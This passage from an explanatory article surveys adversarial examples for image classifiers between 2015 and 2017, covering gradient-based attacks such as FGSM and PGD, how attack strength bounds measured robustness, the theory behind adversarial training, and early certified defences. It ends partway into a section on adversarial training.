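# Adversarial training and architectural defences for image classifiers, 2015 to 2017, and how they were tested

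## What adversarial examples are and how a defence is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The best-studied inputs are images. An attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence.

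Between 2015 and 2017, researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples. Some train the network on these examples, which is called adversarial training. Others change the network's structure or restrict its weights. The papers that proposed these defences reported success, but other researchers soon overturned a large share of the results. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list seventeen papers that found earlier evaluations incorrect or incomplete.

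### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, x, one for each pixel and colour, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network computes a score for every label, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the most probable label. Training requires a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives the true label y a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The training program repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

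The same backpropagation calculation also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if one pixel value alone increased. An attacker can therefore keep the weights fixed and change the image to increase the loss.

Four collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels each (784 numbers), with 10,000 of them set aside for testing.
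- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, 32 × 32 pixels in three colours (3,072 numbers), again with 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, holds digits cropped from photographs of house fronts, in the same 32 × 32 colour format.
- ImageNet holds more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images.

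### What the 2013 experiments found

Researchers have studied deliberate evasion of classifiers, including spam filters, since at least 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) began this work for deep image networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which also coined the term "adversarial examples". They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that makes the network output l for x + r while every pixel stays in its legal range. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, they approximated the solution by minimising c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, and searching over the constant c. A high c keeps the change small but may leave the label as it was, while a low c switches the label but makes the change larger.

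The search succeeded for every image on every network the team studied. An average change of 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, was enough to make AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, label a set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". Small MNIST networks needed larger changes, around 0.06. The team also tested random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable. The classifier still got 51% of the noisy digits right, but it got none of the adversarial digits right, though the changes to them were about a sixteenth of that size.

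Adversarial examples built against one network could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and built adversarial examples against a network trained on the first half. These fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. Random noise of equal size caused errors a little over 2% of the time. When the team scaled the changes up to a size of 0.1, the two adversarial rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise of that size stayed below 3%.

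### Norms and budgets

"Slightly" needs a number. Write δ for the change to the image. Two ways of measuring its size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, so an attacker limited by this norm can make a few large changes or many small ones. The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in the experimenter's chosen norm.

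An ε means little unless its norm is also given. On CIFAR-10, a change that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. With an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, or 0.42, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only about two brightness steps.

Different pixel scales also make ε values harder to compare. Some papers let pixel values run from 0 to 255 and write ε = 8, while others divide by 255 and write the same budget as 8/255 or 0.031. A few use the network's own internal scale. In the ImageNet demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), ε is 0.007, which is one brightness step after the network converts pixels to real numbers. On the 0 to 1 scale, one step is 0.0039.

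Budgets also differ by dataset because some images stay recognisable under larger changes than others. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can often still read a digit after changes of 0.3 per pixel. Carlini and colleagues point out that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable; a common budget for that dataset is 8/255. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image in any dataset into the same flat grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this to reject claims of high accuracy at larger budgets.

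### Why small changes add up

It is natural to suspect that adversarial examples come from some wild irregularity in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for nearly the opposite, that the networks are too close to linear. Their argument starts with a model that simply multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds δ to the input, the score changes by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget the most damaging choice moves every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign (or against it, to lower the score):

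$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε does not depend on n, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to it.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 inputs. With weights of size m = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, a deliberate change moves the score by 0.0314 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. If each input instead moves by the same amount but with a random sign, the effects mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of εm√n, about 0.09. The deliberate change is √n times as strong as the typical random one, a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 and 28 for MNIST.

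A shift of 4.8 is enough to reverse a confident prediction. Suppose a two-class model has a score of 2.4 for the right answer, which corresponds to 92% confidence. The aligned change lowers the score to −2.4 and the confidence to 8%, while the random change leaves the confidence at 91% or 92%. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same effect in a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% at ε = 0.25.

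Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. An attack derived by treating the network as linear works well on them. This linear approximation also helps explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so changing an image in a direction that fools one model tends to fool others.

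This account is probably good close to the image and poorer further out. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that point partly against the gradient, and successful changes matched the gradient's direction less closely as the allowed size of the change grew.

### One gradient step or many

All the standard attacks with a fixed budget try to solve one problem: find the δ within the budget that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as linear around x and takes the best step for that linear function:

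$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack. It computes only one gradient per example, so it is quick enough to run inside a training loop. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this into a multi-step attack, the basic iterative method. It takes small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

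$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big\}$$

Clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. The step size was one brightness level, and the attack ran for min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, or ten steps when ε = 8.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, differs in where it begins:

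$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Each entry of u is a random number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The projection Π returns the nearest point inside the budget, which for the ℓ∞ norm is the same as clipping. The random start matters because the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to how the loss behaves nearby. It also lets the attacker run PGD many times from different points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

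*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that taking many steps instead of one made an attack more effective, especially at larger ε. The attacks targeted an ordinary ImageNet network with about 78% clean accuracy (the share of unmodified images it classifies correctly), pushing each image towards the label the network rated least likely. One step reduced accuracy to 30.8% at ε = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale and 29.5% at ε = 16. Many steps reduced it to 23.3% at ε = 2 and 0.7% at ε = 16. The one-step attack probably gains so little from a larger ε because it follows a direction that was right only at the starting point.

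Some attacks, including the 2013 search and the later Carlini and Wagner attack, look for the smallest change that succeeds instead of working within a fixed budget. The natural measure for these attacks is the average distance between the original and altered images. For fixed-budget attacks, it is accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly.

### What the attacker knows

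In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the defended network, including its weights, and so can compute its gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another network, typically one trained for the same task, and applies them to the target without using the target's weights. This is possible because adversarial examples can carry over from one network to another, as shown in 2013.

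Transfer attacks are usually weaker, since the two networks never match exactly. Carlini and colleagues conclude that any defence able to withstand white-box attacks will also withstand attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold. They also apply a principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defence may rely on a secret key that can be replaced, but not on keeping its method secret.

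Even white-box access helps little if the attacker runs a stock attack with its default settings. Researchers tuned those attacks on earlier networks, and a new defence may cause them to fail by accident. An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence. For example, if the defence includes a processing step that passes no useful gradient, an adaptive attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility".

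### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Ideally, a defence would be measured by its true robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every possible change within the budget. An attack tries only some of those changes. If one works, the network is not robust on that image, but if none does, the attack may have missed an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

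*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) shows formally that a weak attack systematically underestimates the worst-case loss, and that more test images do not correct this. Ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, errs in either direction by chance, and the error tends to shrink as the test set grows. The error from a weak attack can be large. One ImageNet defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy in its original evaluation at ε = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale and 0% under the paper's stronger attack.

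Some checks can expose a loose upper bound on robustness. Carlini and colleagues advise that attacks with many steps should lower accuracy more than single-step attacks, white-box attacks more than transfer attacks, and attacks with large perturbation budgets more than those with small ones. If the results don't follow this order, the attack is at fault. A common cause is gradient masking, where the defence's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples that still exist nearby.

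Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy. An image counts towards certified accuracy if someone can prove that the classifier labels it correctly under every change within the budget. Images without a proof may still be robust, because most proof methods keep the calculation manageable by overestimating what the attacker can do. A certificate covers only the images for which somebody computed it, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on new images.

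The true value can be computed for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used the fact that the common ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged, so the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. Their program treats each undecided unit as a yes-or-no variable, and a solver works through the combinations until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The table gives their results, converted from error rates to accuracy, for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for its own ℓ∞ budget. The last column comes from an older and faster proof method.

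| Budget ε (0 to 1 scale) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Certified accuracy, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

PGD missed adversarial examples for 309 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 and for 976 at ε = 0.4. Although PGD is a strong attack and these networks had no mechanism for confusing it, it overestimated their robustness, especially at large perturbation budgets. The older certificate underestimated their robustness, and by a larger margin.

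Exact calculation usually takes too long on larger networks, which leaves only the two bounds. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report both for a CIFAR-10 network designed to make proofs easy. For an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, they certified 69.9% of test images, and 76.1% survived AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. At 108/255 the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, so the true accuracy at that budget lies somewhere within a 22-point range.

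## Mathematical arguments for robustness

Most defences of 2015 to 2017 rest on one of two mathematical ideas: training the network on the worst input an attacker could make within the budget, or limiting how much the network's scores can change when its input changes slightly. Worst-case training is easier to apply to a large network, but checking that it has worked would require finding the true worst input, which is usually infeasible. Limits on sensitivity can lead to proofs of robustness, and the first defences with such proofs date from 2017 and early 2018.

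### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training picks weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over images x with their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the training problem. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them from 1939 onwards.

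A small value of this objective would guarantee robustness. If the largest cross-entropy loss an attacker can cause on an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, the true label's probability stays above one half under every allowed change, so the classifier's answer stays correct. But this holds only for the true maximum loss, which PGD may not find.

Training also needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights θ. This is complicated because the worst δ depends on θ, so a slight change in the weights may make a different perturbation the worst one. Adversarial training finds a damaging δ, holds it fixed, and computes the ordinary gradient at x + δ, without accounting for this dependence.

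Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this shortcut is correct. For a single image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. Suppose that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction h:

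$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

The maximum here is over all the perturbations δ* that are worst for the current weights. If there is only one, φ is differentiable and its gradient is that of g at δ*. This is because φ is never less than g(θ, δ*) and equals it at the current weights, so the two functions have the same slope there.

Real networks break these conditions in several ways. For example, ReLU and max-pooling units make the loss non-differentiable at some points. Mądry and colleagues answer that these points have measure zero, so training will practically never land on one, which seems fair.

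Danskin's theorem requires the worst perturbation in the allowed region, but PGD finds local maxima, and this problem is hard to dismiss. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" responds by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the perturbation PGD found is the worst. A training step then improves the model against an attacker confined to that region, but it may also make a worse perturbation elsewhere more damaging.

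Ties for the worst perturbation are also a problem. According to a corollary in the same paper, stepping against the gradient at any worst perturbation reduces φ. The proof shows only that stepping along the gradient increases φ, and the two statements are equivalent only when the worst perturbation is unique. For example, if g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, then φ(θ) = |θ|, and every δ is equally bad at θ = 0. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step against it to θ = −0.1 raises φ from 0 to 0.1.

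Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties are common. Mądry and colleagues found many widely separated local maxima with almost equal losses. The main support for the shortcut is their experimental finding that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, changed the problem so that it does meet the conditions. They dropped the fixed budget and charged the attacker for distance instead:

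$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta; x_0) = \max_x \big\{L(\theta, x, y) - \gamma\, c(x, x_0)\big\}$$

The function c could be half the squared Euclidean distance between the altered image x and the original x₀. If the loss curves upwards by at most K in any direction and γ is larger than K, the term −γc curves downwards more strongly than the loss can curve upwards. The expression in braces then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly, and the gradient at that peak is the correct one for training.

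This approach has two limitations. A large γ allows only small perturbations, and the loss must be smooth, so the network must use units such as the exponential linear unit instead of ReLUs. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems for which none is known.

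### What one gradient step penalises

Replacing the loss with its linear approximation around x makes the inner maximisation easy. Under a budget in the ℓp norm,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big[L(x) + \nabla_x L\cdot\delta\big] = L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual is also ℓ2, and the best δ points along the gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget, the dual is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the best δ is the FGSM step.

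Training on FGSM examples is close to ordinary training with a penalty of ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ on the size of the gradient. If the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient average 0.01 in absolute value and ε is 8/255, the penalty adds about 0.96 to the loss.

For logistic regression the result is exact. This model has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and gives the first a probability of σ(w·x + b), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), with ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the model is right. As with any linear score, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower it by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

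$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the position of the penalty matters. In adversarial training it is inside ζ, so its effect fades once the model is confident. If ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the attack raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.31 on an image with a margin of 0, but only from 0.002 to 0.007 on an image with a margin of 6. Weight decay with the same coefficient adds 1 in both cases.

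With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage from an attack even more, because it treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it separately. A single δ usually can't align with every class's weights at once. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the consequence when they trained maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that, left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training images. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit.

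In a deep network the linear approximation can be badly wrong. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, show what it leaves out. Let f be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that an attack succeeds when f becomes positive. Adding up the gradient along the straight line from x to x + δ gives an exact expression for f(x + δ), and from it a bound that holds for every attack:

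$$f(x+\delta) \;\le\; f(x) + \varepsilon \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla f(x')\|_1$$

The FGSM approximation has the same form but uses only the gradient at x. Training can therefore shrink the one-step penalty by making the function flat at the training image and steep just beside it. If the gradient at x is zero, FGSM finds no adversarial example, even though f may jump above zero halfway to the edge of the budget. This is called gradient masking. Raghunathan and colleagues list saturated networks and adversarial training with FGSM among the defences in which other researchers have observed it.

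They also argue more generally that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and that an optimiser minimising this bound will tend towards weights where the bound is loose and the attack fails. Minimising an upper bound is safer because looseness makes the objective larger. This is the strongest theoretical reason to distrust any defence that trains against a weak attack, and it motivates the search for upper bounds.

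### Limiting how far the scores can move

The simplest upper bound comes from the Lipschitz constant. A function g has Lipschitz constant Λ if its output never changes by more than Λ times the change in its input:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le \Lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes Lipschitz continuity as a measure of a network's worst-case sensitivity to small changes in the input. Let g now be the network's list of scores, one for each label. The loss is a function of g with its own Lipschitz constant λ. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to g is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the true label. Its length is greatest when the network puts all its probability on one wrong label, which leaves entries of 1 and −1 and a length of √2, so λ is at most √2.

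Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, chain the two constants together. An input change of size ε moves the scores by at most Λε, and that moves the loss by at most λΛε. Averaging over images gives

$$\text{adversarial loss} \;\le\; \text{clean loss} + \lambda\Lambda\varepsilon$$

No attack appears in this inequality. It covers every change within the budget, including those that no known algorithm would find.

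The difficulty is to know Λ. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. ReLU units never increase distances, so their constant is 1. When one layer feeds another the constants multiply, and for a plain chain of K layers

$$\Lambda \le \|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_K\|_2$$

This bound is the product of the layer norms, so it grows exponentially with depth when every layer has the same norm above 1. For 28 layers, it is 2²⁸ (about 268 million) if each norm is 2, about 14 if each is 1.1, and 1 if each is 1.

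Other common components also increase the bound. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so each input value enters the calculation several times. For a one-dimensional filter of width 3, Cisse and colleagues multiply the spectral norm by √3 to account for this. A residual block, which adds its input to the output of its layers, has a constant of up to 1 plus that of the layers, so a block whose layers have a constant of 1 can double the bound. Parseval networks are designed to keep the constant of every hidden layer near or below 1. They keep the rows of each weight matrix close to orthogonal and replace sums with weighted averages.

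The product of the layers' spectral norms is often far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU unit switches off along the way. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, found that layer-by-layer bounds of this kind were typically worse than those from their own method by many orders of magnitude.

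A single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space would also describe an ideal robust classifier poorly. Such a classifier would give nearly constant scores across large regions and change them sharply between classes, so its Lipschitz constant would reflect only the sharp transitions, even though most images lie well away from them.

### From a margin to a certificate

The bound on average loss does not show which images are safe. For that, one compares the possible movement of the scores with the lead of the winning label. Let m(x) be the score of the true label minus the highest score of any other label. If the scores move by a vector u, the difference between two of its entries is at most √2‖u‖₂, because the worst case raises one score and lowers the other equally. Since ‖u‖₂ is at most Λε, the prediction stays correct whenever

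$$m(x) > \sqrt2\,\Lambda\,\varepsilon$$

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give a short proof of a slightly sharper rule, which divides the predicted label's lead in score over each rival by the Lipschitz constant of that difference. They also extend the rule to ReLU networks, which an earlier proof did not cover because they are not differentiable everywhere.

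The margin and Λ matter only relative to each other. Multiplying the last layer's weights and offsets by ten also multiplies the margin and Λ by ten, but doesn't change the network's robustness. A small Lipschitz constant therefore indicates robustness only if the margins stay large.

A network with Λ = 1 needs a margin of about 0.2 for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (0.141), and about 0.6 for a budget of 108/255. Lai and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 network at these two budgets.

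ℓ∞ budgets are much harder to meet this way. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, so the required margin is about 2.5. An ℓ2 certificate of that size also covers many changes that the ℓ∞ attacker cannot make. It allows, for example, three colour values to flip from zero to full brightness, which has a length of 1.73. The certificate must rule out all of these as well, and will often fail for images on which the ℓ∞ attacker has no chance.

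Weng and colleagues tried to avoid the looseness of global constants by sampling gradients around an image and using extreme value statistics to estimate the largest. Their score, CLEVER, can be computed for ImageNet networks, but it is an estimate and does not guarantee robustness. Networks with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another, scored higher than undefended ones. Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2016 that stronger attacks defeat that defence, so the higher scores are weak evidence of robustness. Sampled gradients may distort the estimate in the same way that they mislead an attacker.

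### The first certified defences

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replaced the global constant with a local one. If the network assigns x to class c, their certified radius is

$$\max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\displaystyle\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le R}\|\nabla f_c(x')-\nabla f_j(x')\|_2},\; R\right\}$$

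The numerator is the lead over label j, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink inside a ball of radius R. A larger ball may contain steeper gradients, but a smaller one caps the guarantee at R, so the method searches for the R that gives the largest guarantee. The fastest rate is hard to compute exactly, but Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound on it for networks with one hidden layer. For such networks with 1,024 hidden units, radii from the global constant averaged between 21% and 69% of the local ones on MNIST, and between 13% and 24% on CIFAR-10. The loss is already large with one hidden layer, so the global product must be poor for a deep network.

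Their defence penalises differences between the class gradients at the training images. As with a one-step penalty, the gradients could be small at those images and large nearby, but the certificate checks the whole ball and would reveal this. On MNIST the penalty increased the certified ℓ2 radii with little or no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the guarantees were not clearly better than with standard regularisation. They report average radii but no certified accuracy at a fixed budget.

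Wong and Kolter produced certificates for deeper networks and for ℓ∞ budgets. Their method finds a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u for the input to each ReLU unit under any allowed perturbation. If both limits have the same sign, the unit is linear over that range. Otherwise its true output follows a bent line, and the method allows any value in the triangle between that line and the straight line joining its ends. With ℓ = −1 and u = 1, a unit that receives 0 outputs 0, but the method allows any output from 0 to 0.5.

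Every constraint is now linear, so a linear program can find the smallest margin between the true label's score and each other label's score. The enlarged set contains every output an attacker could produce within the budget, so if the true label has the highest score throughout the set, no adversarial example exists within that budget.

Solving such a program for every image and rival label would take too long, so Wong and Kolter use the dual problem, in which any valid solution gives a lower limit on the lead. Given the limits on each unit, one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network computes such a solution. The calculation is differentiable, so they train the network to minimise a loss computed from these lower limits.

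Raghunathan and colleagues started from their gradient bound for networks with one hidden layer. The gradient depends on the slope of each hidden unit, which lies between 0 and 1, so they let the attacker choose every slope freely, including combinations that no image could produce. The resulting maximisation resembles MAXCUT, a hard problem about splitting the points of a graph into two groups. They bounded it with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices that works well for MAXCUT. The bound does not depend on the image, so one calculation for each pair of classes covers the entire test set. For a network not trained with their method, the calculations for all 45 pairs of digits took about eight hours.

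The table gives the results for both methods, converted from error rates.

| Method | Test images | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | MNIST | 0.1 | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Linear program | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| Linear program | SVHN | 0.01 | 79.62% | 66.26% | 59.33% |
| Semidefinite program | MNIST | 0.1 | 95.8% | 85% | 65% |

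Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The 94.18% on digits was impressive for its time, only 1.7 points below the accuracy under PGD attack. The SVHN result is much more modest, because a budget of 0.01 is less than three brightness steps and clean accuracy was already below 80%. Wong and Kolter also give a slightly lower certified figure for SVHN, 57.91%, in their text. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of ordinary training, and Wong and Kolter considered ImageNet out of reach without further approximations.

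The success of these proofs depended heavily on how the network was trained. Raghunathan and colleagues obtained a network from Wong and Kolter with the same shape as their own and applied both certificates to both networks. At ε = 0.1, the semidefinite method certified 65% of images on Raghunathan's network and 7% on Wong and Kolter's, while the linear method certified 1% and 74% respectively. Under PGD attack, the networks kept accuracies of 85% and 78%, so both were reasonably robust to it. A failed certificate may therefore reflect a mismatch between proof and network more than actual weakness. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later reduced this mismatch with a tighter relaxation, which gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without regard to it.

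Raghunathan and colleagues also tested the simpler method of penalising spectral norms during training. The resulting network's accuracy against PGD was lower than the accuracy their certified network was guaranteed to keep against any attack. The test used a small network and ℓ∞ attacks, and a penalty is looser than the constraint in a Parseval network. Still, the result suggests that controlling ℓ2 sensitivity may help little when the attack budget is measured in another norm.

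The certificate of Sinha and colleagues is of a different kind, because it covers shifts in the whole distribution of images. Their measure of a shift is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of moving the images from one distribution to the other. If the attacker can afford an average cost of ρ, then for any price γ

$$\text{worst-case average loss} \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \text{average of }\varphi_\gamma$$

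The attacker may use the whole allowance on a few images, so the certificate gives no safe radius for an individual image and is not comparable to the certified accuracies in the table. Training is comparatively fast, at 5 to 10 times the usual time, but the certificate guarantees only what Sinha and colleagues call small to moderate robustness.

### What a proof leaves open

A certificate shows that the prediction will not change within some distance of the input, but not that the prediction is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that users can easily miss the difference. A classifier that gives every image the same label would earn a certificate for every image and be useless. Researchers avoid this problem by counting only test images that the classifier labels correctly towards certified accuracy, but a system in use has no true labels to check against. It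 may certify its prediction for an image that an attacker has already pushed well inside the wrong class.

Wong and Kolter proposed detecting adversarial images by flagging any image without a certificate, which is a proof that no change within ε can alter the predicted label. If an attacker starts from a correctly classified image and changes its predicted label by moving it at most ε, the detector always flags the result, because the original image lies within ε and has a different label. This guarantee does not cover larger changes. The error rates on SVHN imply that the detector would also flag between 20% and 41% of the unaltered test set.

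Limits on a perturbation's norm exclude many changes that people would consider minor. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can alter most of its pixels by large amounts, and these simple changes do fool image classifiers. Wong and Kolter also mention specially made glasses that defeated a face-recognition system by drastically changing a small area of the image. A proof for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not cover the glasses or these rotations and shifts.

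Another limitation is that methods which carry bounds through every layer still need too much time and memory for complex networks or large inputs, as Cullen and colleagues report. Randomised smoothing, a later alternative, classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the vote to compute a radius within which the prediction should not change. It works with almost any network, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and each prediction requires running the network many times.

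Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip the region within the certified radius when searching for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This may hinder an outsider who can only submit images, but a white-box attacker could compute the same radius from the weights.

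## First tests of adversarial training on small images

Szegedy and colleagues tried training on adversarial examples in 2013, but their L-BFGS search was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) was quick enough to make the idea practical. They posted their results in December 2014 and presented them at ICLR in 2015. Most tests over the next three years used small images and one-step attacks.

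### Half clean, half adversarial

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version:

$$\tilde L(\theta,x,y) = \tfrac12\,L(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac12\,L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

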